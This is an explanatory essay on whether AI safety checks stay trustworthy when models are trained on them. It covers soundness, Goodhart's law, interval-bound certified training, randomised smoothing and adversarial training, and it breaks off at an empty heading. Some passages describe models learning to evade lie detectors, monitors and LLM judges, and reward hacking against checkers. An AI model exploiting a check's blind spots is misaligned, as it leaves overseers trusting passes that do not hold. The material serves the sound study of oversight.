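# Does a safety check stay trustworthy once it becomes a training signal?

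## What a safety check says, and why training on it can change that

A safety check is a procedure that takes an AI model, or one of its outputs, and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Some checks are mathematical proofs that slight changes to a network's input cannot change its answer. Others test a program the model wrote, search for inputs that make the model misbehave, look for signs of lying in its internal activity, or have a second model grade its answer. Developers use checks to decide whether to trust a model. Often they also train the model on the same check, which makes whatever scores well more common. The trained model will then usually pass. This may be because it has become safe, or because its bad behaviour now occurs where the check misses it.

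### What a pass establishes

A vehicle emissions test is a check in which a technician runs the car under set conditions and measures the exhaust. The *specification* is the exact property that a pass should establish, here that the car keeps its nitrogen oxides under a limit, on the road as well as in the laboratory. A specification can differ from what people want. They want clean air, but a million cars that each stay under the limit can still pollute a city.

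According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the Volkswagen group sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only while the test ran. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. The test had a *blind spot*, meaning a kind of violation that a check passes in a regular, learnable way. Any car that ran clean under test conditions and dirty elsewhere would pass every time. Engineers could not have designed a car to exploit random errors, such as a meter misreading one car in a hundred. Volkswagen exploited the blind spot on purpose, but training can lead a model to exploit one without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

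A check is *sound* if it never passes anything that violates its specification, and *complete* if it passes everything that satisfies it. Suppose an airline allows suitcases of up to 23 kg. A scale that reads up to 2 kg too heavy, and never too light, is sound because any bag that shows 23 kg or less is within the limit. It isn't complete, since a 22 kg bag may show 24 kg and fail. A scale that reads up to 2 kg too light, and never too heavy, is complete but not sound, because a 25 kg bag may show 23 kg and pass. Soundness concerns only the specification, which here is the weight limit, so a sound scale can still pass a bag that contains fireworks.

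The same two words have a precise meaning for neural networks. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, consider a network that sorts inputs into classes, and a verifier that tries to prove that small changes to an input *x\** leave its class alone. The specification is a statement about every input in a neighbourhood:

for all *x* within distance ε of *x\**, *f*(*x*) ≥ 0,

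where *f*(*x*) lists the margins by which the score of the original class exceeds the score of each rival. The verifier may return true, false or unknown. It is sound if the statement holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the statement holds. A program that hunts for a damaging input and returns true when it finds none is complete, since it cannot find an attack that does not exist. It is unsound because the hunt can miss one that does. Szász and his co-authors add that usage of these terms varies in the literature, and that a proof about the network on paper may not cover the same network running on real hardware.

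### Every case, or most cases

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question he cannot solve and gets the answer 42. He has read that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct.

Their remedy is to have the model prove its answer to a verifier, a simple program that people have written and analysed by hand. Soundness then means that, for every question, wrong answer and possible prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, a small number called the soundness error. The bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how the verifier works. If the verifier accepts a model's answers on a share β of questions, at least a share β − *s*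 of its answers are correct. A model that may submit a thousand wrong answers could get one accepted with probability up to a thousand times *s*, so the developer has to choose *s* with the number of attempts in mind.

A check that uses randomness can still give a guarantee that holds in every case, not just on average. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a conference organiser who wants to know whether a finished schedule breaks any of its *J* requirements. She picks one requirement uniformly at random and checks it. If the schedule breaks any requirement, she finds a violation with probability at least 1/*J*, even if someone designed the schedule to deceive her, because the probability depends on her own random choice. A language model that grades answers (a *judge*) offers no such bound. Judges agree well with human preferences overall,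 but they favour answers for their position, length or authorship, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could exploit those biases.

Researchers usually describe a fallible detector with two rates. Its *true positive rate* is the share of bad cases that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. Both are averages over the cases used to measure them. Training changes the model and therefore the cases the detector has to score, so the old rates may no longer apply even though the detector has not changed. The result may be *evasion*, in which the model keeps the bad behaviour but the detector now scores it as acceptable. A worse outcome is *degradation*, in which good and bad behaviour get such similar scores that no threshold separates them.

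A sound check avoids this problem because "if it passes, the property holds" applies to every model, including one chosen because it passed. The passenger whose scale reads heavy can repack her suitcase twenty times using only that scale, and the bag that passes will still be under 23 kg. A scale that gives the right verdict on 99% of ordinary suitcases doesn't guarantee this, because a suitcase repacked until it passes is no longer ordinary.

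### A thousand candidates

Suppose a model could adopt 1,000 behaviours. One hundred are good and earn a reward of 1. The other 900 are bad and earn 2, perhaps because cheating on a task earns more reward than doing it. A safety check passes all the good behaviours and nine (1%) of the bad ones. Of the 109 behaviours that pass, 100 (92%) are good.

Picking one of the 109 survivors at random will probably give a good behaviour, but picking the one with the highest reward always gives a bad one, because all nine bad survivors earn 2 and every good one earns less. The check and its error rate are the same in both cases.

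Now take a sound check that passes only 40 of the 100 good behaviours and fails everything else. It looks much worse because it rejects 60 good behaviours, but everything it passes is good, so it makes no difference whether the developer chooses among the 40 at random or by reward. If the check recognised none of the good behaviours, its guarantee would still hold but be useless.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how directly training searches for whatever a check scores well. A student who practises for a year with the marking scheme open applies far more of it to an exam than one who skims a single past paper. In the example, a crude measure of pressure is how many of the 109 survivors somebody draws at random and compares before taking the highest-paid one. The pick is bad 8% of the time with one draw, 51% with eight, and 95% with thirty.

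Making the check more accurate would help less than changing the rewards. If the check missed one bad behaviour instead of nine, 101 candidates would survive and 99% of them would be good, but the survivor with the highest reward would still be the bad one. If the bad behaviours earned less than 1, the survivor with the highest reward would be good even with nine misses.

The example also assumes that the nine bad behaviours pass every time, which makes them a blind spot. Suppose instead that the check has the same 1% miss rate but errs at random, so that each bad behaviour passes 1% of the time, and that a behaviour gets no reward when it fails. Over many repetitions, a bad behaviour then gets an average reward of 0.02, compared with 1 for a good one. Training that repeats behaviours and keeps those with the highest average reward will therefore settle on good ones.

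Experiments broadly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers used as rewards, concludes that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. When a model could exploit a checker's wrong passes, its progress stalled or collapsed. Random errors mostly slowed learning, although with a fixed training budget they also lowered the final result. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simulated monitors with purely random errors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

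### Goodhart's law

Economists described this problem before computer scientists did. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. The better-known version is later and blunter, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The mildest is *regressional*, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and should expect some of them to disappoint. In the *extremal* case, the search for high scores reaches conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds, as when the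 wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. In the *causal* case, someone changes the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades. In the *adversarial* case, another party undermines the measure in pursuit of its own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect the money.

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and mathematical work shows when it holds. The measure can be written as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the real goal and ξ is the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the law holds only in a very weak form. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, large errors are common enough that the highest values of *M* go with lower values of *G*, and further optimisation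 does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the measure stays informative however far it is optimised and the goal rises to its maximum. For models that learn from rewards, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plots the true reward against optimisation pressure, from none to full, and measures the damage as the drop from the curve's peak to its end.

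Goodhart's original claim was that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. The relationship between a sound check and its specification is not statistical, because everything that passes the check satisfies the specification, so the law doesn't apply to it. The law can still apply to how well the specification matches what people wanted from it.

### Three ways to use a check

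The pressure on a check depends on how developers use it, and the most direct use is to include it in the *loss*. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a formula that scores the result, with lower scores being better. The *gradient* gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each weight would alter the loss. Training adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many times. When a check is part of the loss, every step uses exact information about which small changes to the network would improve the check's score. This requires a score that varies smoothly with the weights. Bounds on a classifier's possible outputs can provide one, and so can a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input.

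A proof checker that returns only pass or fail gives training no gradient to follow, but its result can still serve as a *reward* or a penalty. In reinforcement learning, the model, or *policy*, produces outputs that are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses a common version called GRPO, which generates a group of responses to each prompt and rates each response against the others. If the policy sometimes produces behaviour that falls in the check's blind spot, training can reinforce that behaviour without any information about how the check works inside. A policy that explores more widely is therefore more likely to find a blind spot. Another method, DPO, learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses and generates no new ones during training, so it has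 less chance to discover a flaw.

Developers can also hold a policy close to where it began. The quantity that GRPO maximises in Cundy and Gleave's experiments is

*J* = *R* − β · *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π₀),

where *R* is the reward, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The term *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the two models' output probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. This is the *KL penalty*. With a high β, a profitable trick that the original model would almost never have produced may cost more than it earns.

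The gentlest way to use a check is as a *filter*. The developer trains the model without the check, applies it to the finished model, and discards the model if it fails. A check that developers reserve for this is a *held-out check*. Training has not pushed the model towards the check's blind spots, so a model that passes is like the random pick from the 109 survivors. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses probabilities to express the difference between filtering and training on a check. Let *A* be the property that matters and *B* a pass. Drawing fresh models until one passes yields *A* with probability P(*A*|*B*), which is 92% in the example, whereas optimising for *B* often yields only the base rate P(*A*), which is 10%. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checks on robot control systems, similarly observes that errors average out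 when the candidates were produced without access to the score.

A filter keeps this advantage only while developers don't use its verdicts to guide training. A developer who adjusts the training recipe after each failure and tries again is also optimising against the check, though slowly and by hand.

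## Training an image classifier on interval bounds

The most direct way to train on a check is to put it in the loss, and a sound check should be the safest kind to use. Image classifiers are a good test of this idea because researchers have trained them on a loss computed from a mathematical proof since at least 2018. Training cannot produce a false pass because the check is sound, but it does produce networks that are unusually easy to prove things about, and these tend to be less accurate.

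### Bounding a network layer by layer

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels, computes a score for each class, such as frog, ship or truck, and outputs the class with the highest score. Someone who knows the network can often change its output by altering the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. As in the earlier verifier example, the specification is that no small change to a picture *x* alters the class the network gives it. Here a change is small if it moves no colour value by more than ε, and researchers call the set of pictures within that limit the *perturbation ball*. The network is *locally robust* at *x* if it gives the correct class *y* for every picture in the ball.

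With ε = 8/255, a common choice, each colour value can rise or fall by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Even a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail has 3,072 colour values, so the number of pictures in the ball, counting whole steps only, has nearly 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all, and a search for one that fools the network can miss it. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight that a standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of ten starting points, failed to make the network misread. An exhaustive search then found a version of it that the network read as a two.

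Their alternative is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. The intervals for the pixels have centre μ = *x* and radius *r* = ε. An *affine* layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a vector of biases *b*. The intervals that come out of it have

centre μ′ = *W*μ + *b* and radius *r*′ = |*W*|*r*,

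where |*W*| is *W* with all its minus signs removed. The centre passes through the layer like any other input. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the sum furthest, and a negative weight pushes as hard as a positive one.

Next comes the *ReLU*, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP only has to apply it to the two ends of each interval:

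[*l*, *u*] becomes [max(0, *l*), max(0, *u*)], where *l* = μ′ − *r*′ and *u* = μ′ + *r*′.

IBP takes the centre and radius of this new interval into the next affine layer and carries on to the class scores. It then compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each rival *i*:

*m*<sub>i</sub> = *l*<sub>y</sub> − *u*<sub>i</sub>.

This is a lower bound on the margin by which the correct class wins. If it is above zero for every rival, no picture in the ball can change the answer. (Gowal and his co-authors get a slightly better bound by merging the last layer with the subtraction.) The check is sound because each interval contains every value its number can take. It isn't complete, because an interval may also contain values the number never takes, and these can make the bound negative even when the network is robust.

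To train on the bound, Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case scores ẑ, using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for all the others. They feed these into the usual classification loss ℓ, alongside the network's actual scores *z*:

*L* = κ · ℓ(*z*, *y*) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, *y*).

The first term falls as the network becomes more accurate on the unaltered picture, and the second falls as its answer becomes easier to prove. A value of ℓ(ẑ, *y*) below ln 2, about 0.69, proves robustness, since the loss cannot get that low unless every *m*<sub>i</sub> is positive. The bounds are built from sums, products and ReLUs, so training can follow their gradient, and computing them takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. The weight κ starts at 1 and typically falls to ½, while ε starts at zero and grows slowly to its target, a gradual increase that Gowal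 and his co-authors found training needed.

### Two networks with the same output

A network with a single input shows what this loss rewards. Suppose *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, and the margin of the correct class is

*m*(*x*) = relu(*x* + 1) − relu(*x*).

For every *x* in that range the margin is (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1, so the network is robust. IBP starts with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The first affine layer turns this into two intervals, [1, 2] for *x* + 1 and [0, 1] for *x*, and the ReLU changes neither. Subtracting the second from the first gives a centre of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and a radius of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the interval [0, 2]. Its lower end is 0, so IBP cannot prove that the margin is positive. The bound is loose because IBP treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. A margin of 0 would require both terms to equal 1, but the first equals 1 only at *x* = 0 and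 the second only at *x* = 1.

Now take a network that ignores *x* and outputs 1 from a bias. Its interval is [1, 1], and the proof is immediate.

Training can get from one network to the other by small steps. Put a dial *a* between them:

*m*(*x*) = *a* · [relu(*x* + 1) − relu(*x*)] + (1 − *a*).

At *a* = 1 this is the original network, and at *a* = 0 it is the constant. For every value in between, the output is still exactly 1 for all *x* from 0 to 1, but IBP gives the interval [1 − *a*, 1 + *a*]. With two classes, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for every *a*, while the worst-case loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 as *a* goes from 1 to 0. If training can adjust only *a*, it will therefore reduce *a* to 0, even though this doesn't change the network's output for any *x* from 0 to 1.

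The constant network does behave differently from the original elsewhere. The original outputs 0 at *x* = −1, and its output rises steadily to 1 between −1 and 0, so it distinguishes inputs near −1 from inputs near 0. The constant network gives every input the same output. A real classifier needs to make thousands of such distinctions, and a loss that penalizes each one will leave it with fewer.

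Training on a sound but loose check therefore selects networks that are easy to verify, which reduces accuracy. More training on IBP cannot make IBP accept a fragile network, though a proof may still address the wrong specification or fail to hold on a computer that rounds its numbers.

Experiments show the same adaptation in full-sized networks. IBP is nearly useless on networks trained in the ordinary way. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) analyse a stack of layers that only rotate their inputs, without enlarging them. They find that the intervals still grow by a factor of about √(2*n*/π) at each layer of *n* neurons, or about eightfold with 100 neurons.

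Gowal and colleagues trained networks on IBP and then compared its results with those of a much slower exact solver. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, IBP could not verify 8.21% of the test images at ε = 0.3, and the solver could not verify 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96% at ε = 8/255. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, with 55.88% for IBP and 49.98% for the solver. For a toy network with two inputs, they plotted the interval bounds around the true range of outputs and saw the bounds tighten during training.

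IBP training clearly lowered accuracy in the largest experiment, which used a shrunken version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. An ordinary network classified 51% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but an attack with ε = 1/255 made it misclassify every picture. The IBP network classified 16% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and 6% provably stayed correct under any change of that size. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

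*Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and provably still classifies correctly after any change within the ball. *Natural accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly when the pictures are unaltered.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

The obvious remedy is a tighter bound. Several methods compute one by tracking how the numbers in a network depend on one another. On the example above, they cancel the two *x* terms and return a margin of exactly 1. One might expect training on a tighter bound to give better networks, because it would not penalize them for harmless distinctions.

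In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) report that training on tighter bounds usually leads to lower certified accuracy in practice. They first ranked five methods by how much robustness each could prove on one ordinary MNIST network. IBP came last with a score of 0.73, and CROWN came first with 3.36. They then trained a network from scratch on each method's bounds and used the same method to certify it. Certified accuracy was 86.8% for the IBP network and 70.2% for the CROWN network. Across four datasets, no tighter method consistently beat IBP, although one did in a single setting, by 41.1% to 40.4%.

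The tighter bounds gave worse results because gradient descent failed to reach good networks, not because the bounds ruled them out. One of the methods, hBox, is strictly tighter than IBP, so it can prove everything IBP can, and the best network by hBox's standard must be at least as good as the best by IBP's. Training on hBox nevertheless gave 83.7%, about three points less than training on IBP.

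Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties that make a bound hard to optimize with gradients. One is *discontinuity*, which they illustrate with a small example similar to the one above. An input *x* between −1 and 1 feeds two identical neurons, each computing relu(*x* + *w*), and the output is one neuron minus the other, which is always 0. While *w* is below 1, the ReLUs may or may not switch off, so hBox treats the two neurons as independent, just as IBP does, and its lower bound on the output is −1 − *w*. This bound falls towards −2 as *w* rises towards 1. At *w* = 1 the ReLUs can no longer switch off, hBox cancels the two terms, and the bound jumps to 0, which is exact. Everywhere below 1, however, following the gradient to raise the bound makes *w* smaller, moving it away from the value where the bound becomes exact.

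The other property is *sensitivity*, or how intricately the bound depends on the weights. As the weights of the first layer shift in some direction, an IBP bound changes in straight segments. A CROWN bound changes as a ratio of two polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case for a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons each. Functions of this kind tend to have many dips where gradient descent gets stuck.

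To separate these effects from tightness, the researchers deliberately made IBP worse. When they widened its intervals by a fixed amount before every ReLU, certified accuracy on MNIST dropped steadily, from 85.4% with almost no widening to 80.0% and then 73.4% as they widened further. Looseness therefore does hurt accuracy when nothing else changes. They also tried a version that widened the intervals by no more than that fixed amount but made the bound jump up and down as the weights changed. With many jumps, certified accuracy averaged 57.0%, compared with 80.0% for the smooth version, even though the jumpy bound was strictly tighter. They then modified the tighter methods to make them smoother or simpler, but improving one property usually worsened another, and no modification beat IBP.

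The tightest sound bound is best for checking a finished network. A developer who puts the check in the loss also needs the bound to change smoothly enough with the network's weights that small updates lead to a good network.

### Training on an estimate, then proving

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measured how close interval bounds came to the true range in small CIFAR-10 networks trained by different methods. The bounds were far tighter in networks trained with IBP, but the paper also found that robustness generally doesn't require so much tightness. The leading methods of recent years therefore use IBP more sparingly, and give up the guarantee during training to do so.

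*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called SABR. At each step, it runs an attack to find a point in the ball where the network does badly. It then draws a much smaller box around that point, shifted if necessary to fit inside the ball, and applies IBP only to that box. This helps because errors grow quickly with the size of the box. Müller and his co-authors found that most affine layers multiplied a box's radius by between 10 and 100. They also proved that when neurons are off more often than on, as in trained networks, the average size of the box leaving a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the size of the box entering it. Shrinking the input box to a tenth of its size therefore shrinks the output box by more than a factor of ten. However, a damaging picture may lie in the ball but outside the small box, where it does not affect the loss.

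MTL-IBP, a method from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, is simpler still. It mixes the loss at the attacked picture with the IBP loss over the whole ball:

*L* = (1 − α) · *L*<sub>attack</sub> + α · *L*<sub>IBP</sub>.

The attack loss can't exceed the true worst case, because a stronger attack might exist, and the IBP loss can't fall below it, so a mixture of the two can land on either side. For example, if the attack loss is 0.2, the true worst case is 0.9 and the IBP loss is 3.0, the mixture with α = 0.1 is 0.48. An upper bound below 0.69 would prove that no picture in the ball defeats the network, but the mixture is not an upper bound, and in this example some picture does.

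De Palma and colleagues tested whether such a mixture works because it estimates the true worst-case loss more accurately than either part. They found that a closer estimate did not necessarily give a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They attribute the mixture's success to being adjustable between the two extremes. The best setting then makes the network just easy enough to verify with the verifier that will be used to evaluate it.

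That verifier is a separate program, and it is sound. After training, researchers usually run one that uses *branch and bound*. It computes tighter bounds than IBP does, and if these are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU that might be on or off and handles each case separately. The ReLU is linear within each case, so the bounds improve. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the picture counts as unproved. The number of cases can double with every split, so the verifier is far too slow to run at each training step.

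The guarantee therefore depends only on the verifier. If training exploits gaps in an unsound loss, images will fail verification on the resulting network. The verifier is the filter described earlier, and because it is sound, its guarantee remains valid however often the developer retrains the network and verifies it again.

A sound filter still needs networks that can pass it, and training on attacks alone doesn't produce them. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network purely on attacks with ε = 2/255. Its natural accuracy was 88.67%, and it answered correctly on 72.41% of the pictures under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks. But a branch-and-bound verifier, given 1,000 seconds per picture, couldn't prove the network robust on any of the first ten. The researchers then trained a second network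 of the same design to match the first network's answers while also minimizing an IBP loss. Its natural accuracy was lower, at 79.21%, and it answered correctly on 68.39% of the pictures under AutoAttack, but the verifier could prove it robust on 65.08%. On another 3.3%, the attacks failed but the verifier couldn't prove the network robust.

### How much these methods can prove

Certified training methods are hard to compare because each has settings that trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers usually report a single point on that trade-off. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared plain IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP (which begins training on CROWN bounds and then moves to IBP) over the whole range. For each method and dataset, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings on the same seven-layer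 network, using bounds that are quick to compute to estimate certified accuracy. They kept the *Pareto front*, the combinations for which no other did better on one kind of accuracy without doing worse on the other. They then ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the networks trained with those settings, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The table shows one point from each front, with natural accuracy first and then certified accuracy, in per cent. Kaulen and colleagues chose these points to compare with results from an earlier benchmark. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

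| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Some of the progress claimed for newer methods came from better tuning. In the earlier benchmark, CROWN-IBP reached 67.60% natural and 57.11% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius. The search found settings that raised these to 76.33% and 60.94%. SABR and MTL-IBP still lead clearly at small radii. SABR tends to do best when natural accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy matters more.

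At ε = 8/255 the four methods perform almost equally well. Plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy, and all four have points on the combined Pareto front. Gowal and his co-authors reached 32.04% certified accuracy at this radius in 2018, so eight years of work on the training method have added about three percentage points. At ε = 2/255 they reached 50.02%, and the best methods have since added about fifteen points.

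The stall seems specific to this family of methods. Melis and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 35.84% at the larger radius with their teacher, narrowly a record for ReLU networks. But their comparison lists SortNet, which is designed so that its output can never change faster than its input, at 40.39%. A network they trained only on attacks withstood AutoAttack on 41.99% of the images. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that more robustness is available than IBP training can currently certify.

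### Proofs about pictures and averages over pictures

Kaulen and colleagues also examined how researchers in certified training choose their settings. A careful experimenter splits the data into three parts, training the network on the *training set*, comparing settings on the *validation set*, and leaving the *test set* untouched until the end so that it can stand in for pictures nobody has seen. These researchers have commonly used the test set to choose their settings. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice clearly problematic, but they did the same in their main experiments to keep their numbers comparable.

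They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, this time choosing settings on a random fifth of the training pictures and using the test set only for the final measurement. At ε = 2/255 the new fronts were worse for every method, with no point that matched the old ones. At ε = 8/255 they were worse almost everywhere. Kaulen and his co-authors conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these networks do on new pictures. Part of the drop may instead come from having a fifth fewer pictures to train on. Still, one would expect results to fall when settings are no longer chosen on the test set, and the same applies to the figures in the table above.

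Tuning on the test set inflates a score through the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which is the mildest form. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, and a network whose true certified accuracy is 65% will typically score about half a point too high or too low on a random sample of that size. Among 300 equally good networks with independent errors, the luckiest would score about 1.4 points too high, and a search that keeps the top scorer would select it. The real networks all face the same test pictures, so their errors overlap and this effect should be smaller. The search also ran each combination of settings only once, which favours those that happened to start from lucky initial weights.

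None of this affects the proofs. If the verifier has shown that no change within ε can alter the network's answer for a particular test picture, that remains true however the developer arrived at the network, even if she tuned the settings on that picture. Certified accuracy is exact as a count of proofs on the test set, but people use it to predict how often the verifier will find a proof for new pictures. That prediction is a statistical estimate, and selection can bias it like any other.

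Such forecasts can also shift when another group repeats the work. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) proposed training a network on IBP bounds while also having it imitate a teacher's internal features. Its published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, which counts valid proofs, was 64.60%. Melis and colleagues ran the method in their own set-up, with a different teacher, and got 59.80% on the same measure. They note that more tuning might narrow the gap.

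A user who needs assurance about one new picture can run the verifier on it instead of relying on the forecast. A successful proof shows that no small change to the picture would alter the network's answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right, because nobody has labelled the picture.

### Certificates with a stated chance of error

Interval bounds and branch and bound scale poorly to very large networks. *Randomised smoothing* scales better, as Jovanović and colleagues note, but its guarantee is only probabilistic and it adds computation every time somebody uses the network. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If one class wins by a large enough majority, a theorem gives a radius within which no change to the picture could alter that answer. De Palma points out that the method works best when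 the limit on changes applies to their total size, measured as a straight-line distance, rather than to each pixel separately.

The theorem concerns the majority over infinitely many noisy copies. In practice the developer has a finite sample, which may overstate the majority by chance. She therefore chooses a failure probability δ, and the procedure allows a large enough margin for sampling error that it issues a false certificate with probability at most δ. This δ is a soundness error, in the sense used earlier for models that prove their answers.

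Suppose δ is 0.001 and the answer for a certain picture is not in fact robust at the radius she wants. One run of the procedure will wrongly certify it at most one time in a thousand. If the run fails and she tries again with new noise, she gets another chance of a false pass. After *k* independent runs, the probability that at least one has passed can be as high as

1 − (1 − δ)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each run has a 0.001 probability of producing a false certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate is 9.5% over 100 independent runs and 63% over 1,000. A developer who retries until the certificate appears, and reports only the last run, can still state a failure probability of 0.001. With interval bound propagation (IBP), retrying does no harm because the same network and picture always give the same interval.

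She can restore the guarantee by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and dividing δ among them. If she allows 1,000 attempts, each with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false certificate, the total chance is again at most 0.001. Each attempt then requires about twice as many noisy copies, by standard statistical bounds.

Reusing the same noise during training creates a further problem. The stated probability of 0.001 depends on drawing the noise after the network is final. If the developer saves one set of noisy copies and trains the network until it passes on them, the network may have learned to classify only those copies, and the probability no longer applies. Drawing fresh noise after training restores the guarantee, even for a network trained hard to pass, just as the conference organiser's random choice protected her against a schedule designed to deceive her.

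## Adversarial training against a fixed attack

A developer who cannot prove that a network is robust can try to break it instead. An *attack* is a program that searches the perturbation ball for a picture the network gets wrong. As a check, it is complete but not sound, since it can miss failures. *Adversarial training* puts the attack in the loss. At each step, the attack alters pictures to fool the current network, and training then corrects the network on those pictures. The pictures change as the network changes, but the search procedure stays fixed. The loss therefore falls if the network becomes robust, or if it changes so that the procedure searches in the wrong place, which often happens with the attack that needs the least compute.

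### One step or many

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as one problem inside another:

min<sub>θ</sub> E [ max<sub>δ</sub> ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the change to the picture, and E is the average over labelled pictures. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer problem is to choose weights that limit the damage. Solving the inner problem exactly at every training step would be far too slow, so developers use an attack to approximate the solution.

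The cheapest is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*)).

This gradient is with respect to the picture, not the weights. For each colour value, its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss, and FGSM moves the value by the full ε in that direction. The result is one corner of the ball, which has 2<sup>3,072</sup> corners for a CIFAR-10 thumbnail. If the loss were linear across the ball, FGSM would always find the corner with the highest loss.

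*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

δ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = clip(δ<sub>*t*</sub> + α · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ<sub>*t*</sub>), *y*)), −ε, ε).

The clipping moves any entry that has left the ball back to the boundary. PGD usually starts from a random point, and an evaluator can restart it several times and keep the worst result for the model. Each step requires another gradient computation, so training on a ten-step attack takes several times as long as training on FGSM.

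Unlike the IBP loss, an attack's loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which can stay high even when training reduces the attack's loss.

### Passing the attack without becoming robust

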